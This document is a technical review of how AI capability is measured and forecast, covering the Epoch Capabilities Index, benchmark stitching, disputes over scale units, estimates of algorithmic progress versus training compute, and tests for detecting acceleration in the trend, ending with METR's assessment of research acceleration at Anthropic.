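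Each added dimension gives every model another unknown to estimate, and many models have only a handful of scores. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) uses four scales, including agentic capabilities and fluid intelligence, and places groups of people on them too. It estimates that the best models were reaching the level of a skilled generalist on agentic capabilities in summer 2026, while human experts still led on fluid intelligence. But four of the ten runs settled on a different solution, which moves the forecast dates by a few months to years.

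### Errors that questions share

*AI Cartography* tests the one-number assumption on individual questions instead of benchmark averages. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues used the answers of more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard's six benchmarks to compare six hypotheses about the abilities behind those answers. For each hypothesis, they repeatedly sampled questions, fitted the proposed structure to the correlations between answers, and checked how well it predicted held-out answers.

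| Proposed structure | Misfit to the correlations (RMSEA) | Accuracy on held-back answers (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| A separate, unrelated ability for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| A separate ability for each benchmark, all correlated | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general ability that drives six narrower ones | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| A general ability plus six unrelated specific ones | 0.05 | 0.95 |
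| A general ability plus six correlated specific ones | 0.04 | 0.77 |

Lower misfit is better. AUC is the chance that the structure gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The structure in the last row matches the correlations most closely but predicts held-back answers poorly, a sign that it has fitted noise. Hardy and colleagues prefer a general ability plus six unrelated specific ones, which does well on both measures. A single general ability comes fairly close, so assuming one, as stitching does, is not a bad simplification for these tests.

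Whichever structure they used, some questions remained correlated in ways that the abilities could not explain. This matters because the usual error bars assume that, once a model's ability is known, its errors on different questions are independent. A small correlation can undo much of the benefit of a long test. For n questions with an average leftover correlation of r, the standard error of a score s is

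√(s(1 − s)/n) × √(1 + (n − 1)r)

At a score of 50% on 500 questions, the standard error is 2.2 points if r is zero. If r is 0.02, the standard error rises to 7.4 points, the same as for a test of 46 independent questions, and adding more questions of the same kind hardly reduces it.

Hardy and colleagues also split the variation in scores by source. The identity of the contributor who submitted a model accounted for about 9%, more than the model's architecture or the way it was tuned. They warn that this figure also reflects documentation habits and unrecorded differences in training, so it does not isolate the contributor's own effect. Some of it is therefore real capability. Another version of the analysis gave 12%, but its fit was unreliable.

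Another result favours a general score over raw ones. Hardy and colleagues measured how consistently scores rise with model size across benchmarks, contributors, architectures and types of tuning:

reliability = (average slope)² / [(average slope)² + variance of the slopes between groups]

The reliability was 0.53 for raw leaderboard scores, which means the slopes varied by almost as much as the average slope. It was 0.97 for the general ability, where the slopes varied by about 18% of the average. A law that relates size to raw scores may therefore fail for another benchmark or another contributor's models, while one that relates size to general ability varies much less.

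These figures come from freely downloadable models, many of them variants of a few originals, and may not hold for leading commercial models. Researchers cannot repeat most of the analysis with the ECI, which uses only each benchmark's overall score.

### Which tests count, and how much

A capability score is in effect a weighted average, so it depends on which tests go into it. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Six of the 13 tests that Epoch AI runs itself are in mathematics, and four of those six are versions or tiers of FrontierMath.

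Entering one benchmark more than once can shift a model's score. Suppose a model's programming result implies an ECI of 150 and its mathematics result implies 160. If both tests have the same weight, the model's overall ECI is about 155. Splitting the mathematics test into two similar halves and entering them separately raises it to about 157, although the model has answered no new questions. The effect on the real index is smaller because it uses many more benchmarks, and a model may have taken only one version of FrontierMath.

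To test how much the choice of benchmarks matters, Ho and colleagues refitted the scale 100 times, randomly dropping some benchmarks each time. Across these refits, the best models improved by a median of 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the 0.55 found with every benchmark, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64. The result doesn't seem to depend on any single benchmark. But the full collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and random subsets of it usually will too, so this test cannot show what rate a more balanced collection would give.

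Developers also influence the index by choosing which results to publish. Suppose a developer runs ten benchmarks, the model's scores vary around their predicted values with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the developer publishes only the five results that are highest relative to prediction. Those five will be about 7 percentage points too high on average. On benchmarks with a slope of 0.15 and scores near 50%, that adds about 2 ECI points, as much as GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Fable 5.1 in September. Independent testing reduces this bias.

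Ho and colleagues tried to measure the combined effect of selective reporting and training aimed at particular tests. They called a benchmark "optimized-for" if any of eight leading developers had published a score on it. Using only benchmarks from 2024 or later, they estimated each model's capability once from nine such benchmarks and once from ten others. Capability estimates from the optimized-for benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, or about 3 ECI points. Random divisions of the same benchmarks often produced gaps as large, with an average p-value of 0.22.

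The test therefore found no clear sign of gaming, but with so few benchmarks it could easily have missed a modest effect. It also could not detect training that raised scores on both groups of benchmarks without making the model more useful.

Errors in a benchmark's answer key lower its ceiling, which distorts ECI estimates most for strong models. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.15 and a true ceiling of 92%, a score of 90% implies an ECI about 11 points too low if the ceiling is assumed to be 100%.

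Some choices in measuring capability have no correct answer, such as how to score a model that cannot process images. Gregory Lewis (2026) discusses this case in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. As Lewis understands it, the ECI leaves out image tests for such a model. That is fair if the aim is to measure reasoning, but generous if the aim is to measure what a user can do with the model.

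### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

Lewis's main objection is to the distances on the scale, and Lewis argues that no interval scale of capability exists. On an interval scale, equal differences in the numbers stand for equal differences in the thing measured. Celsius is one, since going from 10° to 20° is the same rise in temperature as going from 20° to 30°. An ordinal scale only gives an order, like finishing places in a race. Anyone who says that AI progress has sped up, or that one release was twice as big a leap as another, needs an interval scale.

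Raw benchmark scores fail this requirement because the last few points may be much harder, or much more important, than the ones before. An essay called *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* had already objected to plotting scores over time and looking for speed-ups and turning points. Stitching is meant to solve the problem by converting scores into capability, but the conversion depends on the curve assumed to relate the two.

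With a logistic curve and a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 88% and a rise from 88% to 98% each count as a gain of 2 units of capability. With Ho and colleagues' straight-line version, which fitted the data about equally well, the first rise counts for nearly four times as much as the second.

In principle, data can show which curve is right. Chess officials replaced the bell curve in Elo ratings with a logistic curve because the logistic curve better matched how often weak players beat strong ones. This is harder to test for AI because the two curves differ most at very high and very low scores, where benchmark results are least informative.

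Lewis considers this a minor problem as long as every benchmark has the same type of curve. Switching from one reasonable curve to another shifts individual models slightly but does not change the overall pattern. To demonstrate this, Lewis replaced each model's ECI with its rank. ECI and rank correlate at about 0.97, and the plots look very similar.

This supports the order of the models but is little evidence about the distances between them. The numbers from 1 to 10 also correlate at 0.97 with their squares, although the gaps between the squares grow from 3 to 19. Rank is also a poor measure of the speed of progress, because a company that releases one big improvement as a hundred small upgrades would raise the top rank by 100 instead of 1.

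The larger problem arises if benchmarks can have curves of different types. Suppose the best model's score on a benchmark rises from 12% to 50% to 88% over three years:

| Year | Score | Capability C, logistic curve | Capability on a stretched scale, C² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 88% | 3 | 9 |

Capability rises by a steady 1 unit a year on the logistic scale, where score = σ(2(C − 2)), but its yearly gain grows from 3 to 5 units on the stretched scale, where C′ = C². Both scales predict the same scores because the stretched scale uses a different curve, σ(2(√C′ − 2)). Adding more benchmarks does not distinguish the two scales, since their curves can be stretched in the same way. Only the assumption that every benchmark follows a logistic curve rules out the stretched scale. Without that assumption, any stretch that keeps the models in order fits the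 scores equally well.

Lewis sees no reason why chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks should all have the same type of curve, and notes that some of the plots on Epoch AI's website look less S-shaped than others. The shape also depends on a benchmark's mix of questions. If half are easy and half are very hard, the curve has a flat stretch in the middle.

Benchmarks with equal slopes would partly solve the problem, because one unit of capability would add the same log-odds of success on every benchmark. The unit would then have a definite meaning, as in chess ratings. Lewis accepts this but says the scale would still measure success at answering test questions. A model that beats another on 99.9% of programming problems has winning odds of about 1,000 to 1, but it isn't necessarily 1,000 times better at programming.

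The estimated gaps between well-known models can differ from people's impressions of them. When Ho and colleagues included data from before 2023, they put GPT-3 at 1.01, GPT-4 at 1.62 and GPT-5 at 2.61. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is 1.6 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though many people found it less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change less noticeable, or that sparse data made the early estimates unreliable. Lewis thinks the mismatch may not need an explanation, because the fit's assumptions determine the size of the steps.

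One reader of the essay replied that temperature has a similar problem. A chemist and a physicist working near absolute zero could reasonably prefer different scales, but scientists settled on one that works for many purposes. This is a fair defence of using the ECI, since a scale can be useful without being the only correct one. But physicists can check a thermometer against fixed points and a theory of heat, and AI researchers have no comparable way to check the ECI. Another reader wrote that practically everyone who works on these metrics agrees with Lewis.

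### Tests designed around current models

Benchmark designers usually aim for tasks that are difficult but not impossible for the best current models. Benchmarks therefore change along with the models, and a change in the benchmarks can look like a change in the pace of progress.

Suppose that models' reasoning and knowledge both improve by 1 unit a year, so an index that weights them equally also rises by 1. Developers then shift their effort, and reasoning improves by 1.5 units a year and knowledge by 0.5. The equally weighted index still rises by 1. But if designers respond with new tests that raise the weight of reasoning to 80%, the index rises by 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.3 units a year, a 30% speed-up that comes entirely from the new weights.

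Lewis suspects that something similar contributed to the faster rise of the ECI from 2024, when reasoning models and many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared. In Lewis's analysis of Epoch AI's data, benchmarks released from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones, and up to twice as steep without the penalty on large values. One would expect steeper slopes if the newer tests were better matched to the differences between newer models.

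This evidence is only suggestive, as Lewis says. The newer tests may really separate models more sharply, in which case the equation handles them correctly. Older benchmarks may also have shallow estimated slopes because most of their scores are near the ceiling. A shift towards reasoning is not necessarily an error either. If reasoning matters more for the tasks people now give models, an index that tracks it could be closer to what people want to measure.

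School testing has a similar difficulty. Testers link exams for different ages on one scale so they can track children over many years. Depending on the method, the same results can show the gaps between children widening or narrowing with age. Those testers may have hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils, while the ECI is based on dozens of benchmarks and a few hundred models, most of which have been tested on only a minority of the benchmarks.

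### Uses that survive the objection

Stretching the ECI's scale does not change the order in which it ranks models. The choice of benchmarks can change that order, so a lead of a few points means little. Stretching the scale also leaves predicted benchmark scores the same, because the capabilities and the benchmark curves change together. A reader can therefore use the ECI to predict a model's score on a benchmark it hasn't been tested on without deciding whether the ECI's units are real.

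Rough comparisons between gaps are also reasonable when the gaps differ greatly in size. Lewis points out that people can judge the United States to be much closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is, without having a unit of democracy. Similarly, we can safely say that the gap of 1.05 units between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is larger than the gap of 0.14 between Grok 4 and GPT-5. Claiming that one gap is exactly twice another requires much stronger justification.

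Claims about speed are the least secure. A claim that the pace of progress has doubled holds only for a particular set of tests and type of curve. Researchers could check it by refitting the scale with other curves, or by scoring each model only on benchmarks that existed when it came out. In a reply to a reader, Lewis expected the speed-up to survive both checks. Lewis would count a failure as strong evidence against the speed-up but would not treat success as proof, because it may be impossible to tell a real change of pace from a gradual change in the tests using the scores alone.

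## From capability scores back to training compute

Once stitching has produced capability scores, researchers can compare them with training compute to estimate how much of a model's capability came from a larger training run and how much from better methods. The estimate depends on how much extra compute increases capability, which is very uncertain from public data.

### What compute buys and what methods add

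Ho and colleagues relate their capability estimates to training compute with a straight line:

C_m = k · ln F + b

Here k sets how fast capability rises with compute, and b stands for the quality of a model's training methods and data. With their central estimate of k = 0.168, multiplying compute by ten raises capability by 0.168 × ln 10, or about 0.39 units, which is about 9 points on the ECI. Doubling compute adds about 3 points.

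Solving for compute gives

F = exp((C_m − b)/k)

If b rises by Δb, the compute needed for a given capability therefore falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). Suppose a model reaches a capability of 1.80 with 10²⁴ FLOP. Its b is 1.80 − 0.168 × 55.26 = −7.48. The minus sign has no significance, because b is the capability found by extending the line back to a model trained with a single operation. A year later, another model reaches 1.80 with a sixth of the compute. Its b is −7.18, so methods have improved by 0.30 units.

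"Methods" is a loose label, because b includes anything that raises scores without adding to the recorded compute, such as longer reasoning during a test or practice on test-like questions. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet its estimated capability is 0.56 units higher. Since less compute lowers the capability the equation predicts, the increase in b must account for more than the whole difference.

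### Estimating k inside one family

To isolate the effect of compute, Ho and colleagues fit the line within single model families. Models in a family share a training recipe, so b should be constant and the slope should be k. Comparing successive frontier models would mix the effect of compute with changes in b. The frontier rises by about 0.55 units a year. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, attributing the whole rise to compute gives k = 0.37, more than twice the family-based estimate.

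They also drop distilled models, whose recorded compute leaves out the compute used to train the larger model they learned from. This is hard to do consistently because developers often don't disclose distillation. Ho and colleagues suspect that even o3, a frontier model, may have learned partly from GPT-4.5. Keeping distilled models let them add Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, with a k of 0.15, but lowered the average k only from 0.168 to 0.163.

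Among non-distilled frontier models, b rose by 0.297 units a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year in total. The remaining 0.25 units or so must come from extra compute, which would have to grow by a factor of exp(0.253/0.168), or about 4.5, each year. On these figures, methods account for slightly more than half of the progress.

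Measured growth in compute is close to this. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts it at a factor of 5 per year for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives a factor of 4.4 per year since 2010 for the wider group of notable AI models.

The match shows that the models in the calculation are fairly typical of the frontier, but it is not evidence that k is right. Ho and colleagues calculate b by subtracting k · ln F from capability, so subtracting the trend in b from the trend in capability mostly recovers the compute growth that went in. The three families they used show this. The last column applies the same subtraction to each family's figures:

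| Family | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly fall in compute needed (95% interval) | Implied yearly growth in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2–10) | 4.0× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1–10) | 4.3× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7–50) | 3.5× |

The implied growth in compute hardly changes, while the estimate of algorithmic progress changes fivefold.

### Why three families cannot settle k

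Small errors in k matter so much because it appears in the denominator of an exponent. If the frontier rises by 0.55 units a year and compute grows by a factor of G, then

yearly fall in compute needed = exp(0.55/k)/G

With G = 4.5, this gives 3.5 for k = 0.20, 5.9 for k = 0.168 and 22 for k = 0.12. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the low value for Llama 3.1, but as far as they know its smaller models were not distilled, and they found no strong reason to exclude it. Without Llama 3.1, the average k would be 0.19 and compute needs would fall about fourfold a year instead of sixfold.

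Each family has only four models, and all three families come from Meta. The intervals in the table reflect only the uncertainty in the trend of b, with k taken as known. By a rough calculation, if the three values of k were a random sample from all training recipes, the 95% interval for the average k would run from about 0.06 to 0.27. The yearly fall in compute could then be anything from less than twofold to more than a thousandfold. The upper end is implausible, but these three slopes alone can't rule it out.

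Ho and colleagues also fitted one line to every model with a compute estimate. This gave a much more precise k of 0.22 (95% interval 0.19 to 0.24) and a 2.7-fold yearly fall at the capability frontier. But the line's slope again includes some gains from better methods, so k is probably too high and the rate of progress too low. A regression that also included release date gave a 20-fold yearly fall.

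Another approach avoids k. For each of ten narrow ranges of capability, Ho and colleagues found the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through their compute over time. The compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, depending on the range, with a median of about 10. Lines through so few models can be wildly wrong. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from those two models would give a 240-million-fold improvement in a year.

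### Other estimates of algorithmic progress

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), an Epoch AI study of several hundred models, provides the best-known earlier figure: the pretraining compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of about three each year. The study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. The economist Parker Whitfill objected that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, perhaps making progress look nine times as fast as it was. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the study's lead author calls the objection potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

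Developers' training methods differ in efficiency. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the AI company matched the loss of DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model on private code with about 1/48 of the compute. The ratio was 45 on research papers and 127 on mathematics problems. With k = 0.168, a 48-fold advantage would produce a capability gap of 0.65 units between models released in the same year, which is more than a year of frontier progress. This conversion is rough because Magic compared losses rather than benchmark scores.

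Later estimates have mostly been higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability level falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. It tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach each level over time. A reader commented that the high figure is mainly due to Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which used a lot of compute for their level of capability.

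A hypothetical example shows how such models affect the estimate. Suppose the first model to reach a level uses 10²⁶ FLOP, although the best methods of the time would need only 2 × 10²⁵. If those methods improve threefold in a year, the next model can reach the same level with 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The observed fall in compute is 15-fold, five times the improvement in the best methods. The larger number is useful for predicting how soon competitors can copy a new capability with little compute, but it is the wrong number for forecasting the frontier itself.

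*The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. The estimate includes post-training, for which there is little public data. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about 4× a year, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

Controlled experiments give much lower rates. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. They used these pairings to train small models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, then tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model recipes by a factor of 3.7. Together, the newest recipe and data improved efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year.

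That combined rate is about 15-fold over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains gives 44-fold. Estimates that multiply individually measured improvements can therefore be much too high. Patel and Han's own rate may be too low for large models, because some improvements mainly stabilize large training runs and hardly matter in small experiments. Careful data selection may instead make it too high, because small models have less capacity to spare for poor text.

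### Innovations that need scale

The equation assumes that better methods raise b and leave k unchanged, so that an improvement saves the same share of compute in a small run as in a large one. Some innovations instead make the line steeper. Suppose an old recipe has k = 0.15, a new one has k = 0.18, and the two perform equally well at 10²⁰ FLOP:

| Compute used with the new recipe (FLOP) | Compute the old recipe would need (FLOP) | Efficiency gain |
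|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 10²⁰ | 1× |
| 10²² | 2.5 × 10²² | 2.5× |
| 10²⁴ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.3× |
| 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 16× |

If a developer's compute grows fivefold a year, the gain from the new recipe grows by 38% a year even if nobody invents anything else. A study based only on dates would count this growth as continuing algorithmic progress.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) found evidence of this effect in the most important change of the past decade, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. Before 2017, leading language models were often LSTMs, which read text one token at a time and carry a memory forward. Nearly all current language models are Transformers, which let each token draw directly on all the earlier ones. Gundlach and colleagues trained small versions of both, with at most 29 million parameters, and measured the compute each needed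 to reach the same loss.

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer at a high loss and 29 times as much at a lower one. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2017 gives a gain of about 77 times. For 2023 budgets, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the estimated gain from moving to an early Transformer, sized as Kaplan and colleagues advised, is 352 times. Splitting compute between model size and data as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend multiplies that gain by 3.7, a factor that also grows with scale. The other innovations included in the estimate multiply it by only 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360 times.

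The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale. By contrast, undoing several later refinements to the Transformer barely changed how its loss fell with compute. Most of these refinements each saved less than half the compute, and their combined benefit was smaller than the product of their separate benefits.

These results help explain why the 2024 study found a total gain of 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023 when small experiments find less than 100. But the evidence supports the direction of the effect much better than its size. The large-scale figures extrapolate from experiments with tiny models by several orders of magnitude, so a small error in either slope becomes a large error at 10²² FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better settings for large LSTMs might narrow the gap.

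If gains depend on scale, the yearly rate of progress also depends on the older method used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays constant at a factor of 2.

The zero depends on an assumption about mixture-of-experts models. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, cites one study that found a 7-fold gain from these models at 10²² FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. In both, the advantage grew with compute. Using the larger totals in the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, Forethought also reports that efficiency improved 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 when compute grew as it did historically, but only 155-fold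 with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

Over shorter periods the distortion is much smaller. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the new model with the 2025 methods would take 10²⁶ FLOP, so the apparent gain is a factor of 3.3. To remove the effect of scale, the company can train a model with the 2026 methods and 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the gain at constant compute is a factor of 2.5.

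Davidson guesses that AI companies compare methods every few months, in which case little of the progress they measure comes from added scale. This is plausible, but companies rarely publish the scaling curves needed to check it. Outside estimates that cover many years are more likely to include progress that comes from added scale.

### What this means for forecasts from compute

The split between compute and methods matters for forecasts once compute stops growing at its recent pace. Suppose compute goes from growing 4.5-fold a year to doubling each year. If methods improve independently of compute, capability rises by 0.168 × ln 2 + 0.297, or about 0.41 units a year. If better methods raise capability only as compute grows, both contributions slow in proportion and the rise is about 0.25. If compute stops growing, capability rises by about 0.30 units a year under the first assumption and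 doesn't rise under the second.

Recent experience is evidence against the zero. *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that capabilities improved over the previous year with little growth in training compute, and suggests that better data is the more likely explanation. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that much of the recent gain in capability had come from better algorithms, with the same compute or less, according to *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報.

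Compute may still limit how quickly researchers find such improvements. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* presents a literature review and small-scale tests which suggest that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. A method that helps only in large runs can show no benefit in a small experiment.

Forecasts for a single very large training run depend directly on k. With methods held fixed, a hundredfold increase in compute adds 0.55 units if k is 0.12 and 0.92 if it is 0.20. At the frontier's recent pace, the smaller gain equals one year of progress and the larger about 20 months. If newer methods have made the line steeper, k values from the Llama families may be too low for today's largest runs.

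The same uncertainty affects rules that apply only above a fixed amount of training compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of algorithmic progress from 3 to 60 times a year. After three years, a developer could reach the same capability with 1/27 of the compute at the low rate, or less than 1/200,000 at the high rate. Forethought argues that a cap on training runs would remain effective longer than these estimates imply if most past gains came from scale-dependent methods, because developers under the cap could not fully benefit from them. But Patel and Han found large gains from better data even in very small runs, and distillation helps small models too, so a fixed cap would probably still weaken over time.

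## Extrapolating the stitched trend and detecting acceleration

Stitched scores cover a longer period than most single benchmarks, so forecasters can fit a line to them and extend it. They don't need compute figures, but they must assume that progress will continue at its past pace. That pace rose in 2024, and researchers disagree about whether it rose again in late 2025 and why.

### The straight-line forecast

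Ho and colleagues fitted a line to the estimated capability scores of frontier models, meaning those with the highest score when they came out. These scores rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Extended three years to October 2028, the line reaches about 4.4 units. GPT-5, the best model in the data, scored 2.65, so the forecast implies two more gains as large as the one from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

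The interval for the slope implies a gain of between 1.4 and 2.0 units over the three years. This range accounts for uncertainty about the past slope but not for a change of pace. Ho and colleagues suggest that progress could slow if training compute grows more slowly, or speed up if AI systems start to accelerate the research that improves them.

The leading developers were close to each other. The ten best models in the study were within about 0.2 units of each other, which is only about four months of frontier progress at the trend's slope.

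A backtest fits a model to data up to a past date and checks its forecast against what followed. Ho and colleagues fitted their line to the scores available at the start of September 2024, a date they chose as a worst case, and found that it slightly underestimated scores over the following year. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, and reasoning models set every later record in the data.

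The error could easily have been larger. In their later analysis, capability rose by only 0.35 units a year before spring 2024. Extending that pace from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 gives 2.21 for August 2025, when GPT-5 reached 2.65. The shortfall of 0.44 units equals about 10 ECI points.

Scores published since the forecast allow another check. One unit on the original scale is about 24 ECI points, so 0.55 units a year is about 13 points. The table extends that pace from GPT-5 in August 2025, with a range based on the interval for the slope:

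| Model | Date | ECI | Forecast | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 162 | 159 | 158–161 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 | 161 | 159–163 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 | 164 | 162–167 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 166 | 163–170 |

The forecast was fairly accurate until June 2026 and then fell 5 to 8 points short. Claude Fable 5.2 reached its score about seven months earlier than the line predicts. This is only a rough check, because Epoch AI has since added benchmarks and changed how it fits the scale.

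The best models' scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5 a 90% interval of 159 to 166. The interval for GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, is only about 2 points wide, probably because GPT-5.1 is close to GPT-5, whose score is fixed.

### Finding a bend in the line

Ho and colleagues also designed a test for sudden acceleration. A program fits a line with a single bend to the frontier scores, placing the bend at the date that gives the best fit. It reports an acceleration if the slope increases at the bend by at least a set factor, such as two.

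The researchers tested this method on artificial data. The simulated models improved steadily and then sped up to two, four or eight times the original pace, while benchmarks became harder at a constant rate. The researchers calculated the models' scores, stitched them together and ran the program on the result. With moderate noise and all models accelerating, the program detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months.

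Noise affected the delay most. Raising the noise eightfold made detection take about four times as long. Detection also took longer when only a quarter of the models accelerated, but the size of the acceleration made little difference.

False alarms are a more serious weakness. In simulations with no acceleration, the program reported acceleration 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% under some conditions. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that the pace has doubled, and the program always detects a real doubling. After an alarm, that probability rises only to 0.20/(0.20 + 0.80 × 0.38), or about 40%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to look for other evidence.

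On the real scores, the program put the bend in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before then and 0.689 units a year afterward. The later rate was 1.95 times the earlier one, just below the twofold threshold. Epoch AI found a similar change in the ECI, from about 8 points a year to about 15. It also found a 40% acceleration in October 2024 in the time horizon measured by the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes humans, that the model completes at a stated success rate.

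The bend in April 2024 comes five months before the first reasoning models, but they could still be the cause. Epoch AI fitted one line to record-setting reasoning models, which improved by 14 points a year, and another to record-setting models without reasoning, which improved by 6. In September 2024, the reasoning line starts about 5 points above the other. A continuous line with one bend cannot jump that gap, so it has to get steeper before September. Extended backwards, the reasoning line crosses the other in about February 2024.

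The size of the acceleration depends on where the data start. The pace rose 2.3-fold compared with Epoch AI's figure of 6 points a year, which starts with GPT-4 in March 2023. The record hardly moved for almost a year after that. The pace rose 1.9-fold compared with the figure of 8 points a year, which uses scores going back to December 2021, but Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

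### Eight curves and four measures

Progress can speed up gradually or at a single date. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight ways of describing the trend: a straight line, separate lines for reasoning and other models, a line with an optional bend, and five curves that steepen over time. The steepest of the five is a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a particular date.

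The study applied these curves to four measures of capability:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- an index of mathematics problems from several benchmarks
- an index based on WeirdML, the test of machine-learning programming

Epoch AI built the last two by applying item response theory to individual questions.

Epoch AI tested each curve on scores left out of the fit. For the ECI, the researchers first fitted the curves to scores up to June 2024 and measured their prediction errors over the next six months. They then added one more observation, refitted every curve and tested it again, repeating this until they ran out of data. A flexible curve that merely follows the noise in past scores does badly on this test.

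They also selected the data in four ways. One used only record-setting models, another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and a third drew a gradual line between one record and the next, so that a series of small releases would not look like faster progress. The main conclusions were the same each time.

A single straight line did poorly on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Separate lines for reasoning and other models did best across the three measures. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But on each measure, several steepening curves did about as well, and removing a few observations could change which did best.

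Curves that can hardly be told apart in past data can give very different forecasts. These four invented curves have the same values in the first three columns and never differ by more than 0.7 points in between:

| Curve | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line with a bend at year 1 | 100 | 108 | 120 | 132 | 144 |
| Quadratic | 100 | 108 | 120 | 136 | 156 |
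| Exponential | 100 | 108 | 120 | 138 | 165 |
| Hyperbola | 100 | 108 | 120 | 140 | 180 |

The hyperbola becomes infinite in year 6. With scores uncertain by about 3 points either way, a forecaster might still not be able to tell the quadratic from the exponential in year 3.

On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best, so there was no sign of acceleration. Models taking this test get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers' recent reinforcement learning has not focused on these conditions. The index also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real change.

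The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming. A program can check the answers in these areas, which makes the tasks well suited to reinforcement learning. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have accelerated as much.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The scores from autumn 2026 may show a second acceleration. The 14-point reasoning trend, fitted to records up to June 2026, reaches about 168 in November, 6 points below Claude Fable 5.2's score. All 13 models behind that trend were within about 2 points of it. Bogaart and colleagues also found Fable 5.2 above the earlier trend but called its score "just one data point".

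Stronger evidence comes from inside Anthropic. The company has its own version of the ECI, called the AECI, which also covers models it has not released. The AECI is central to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

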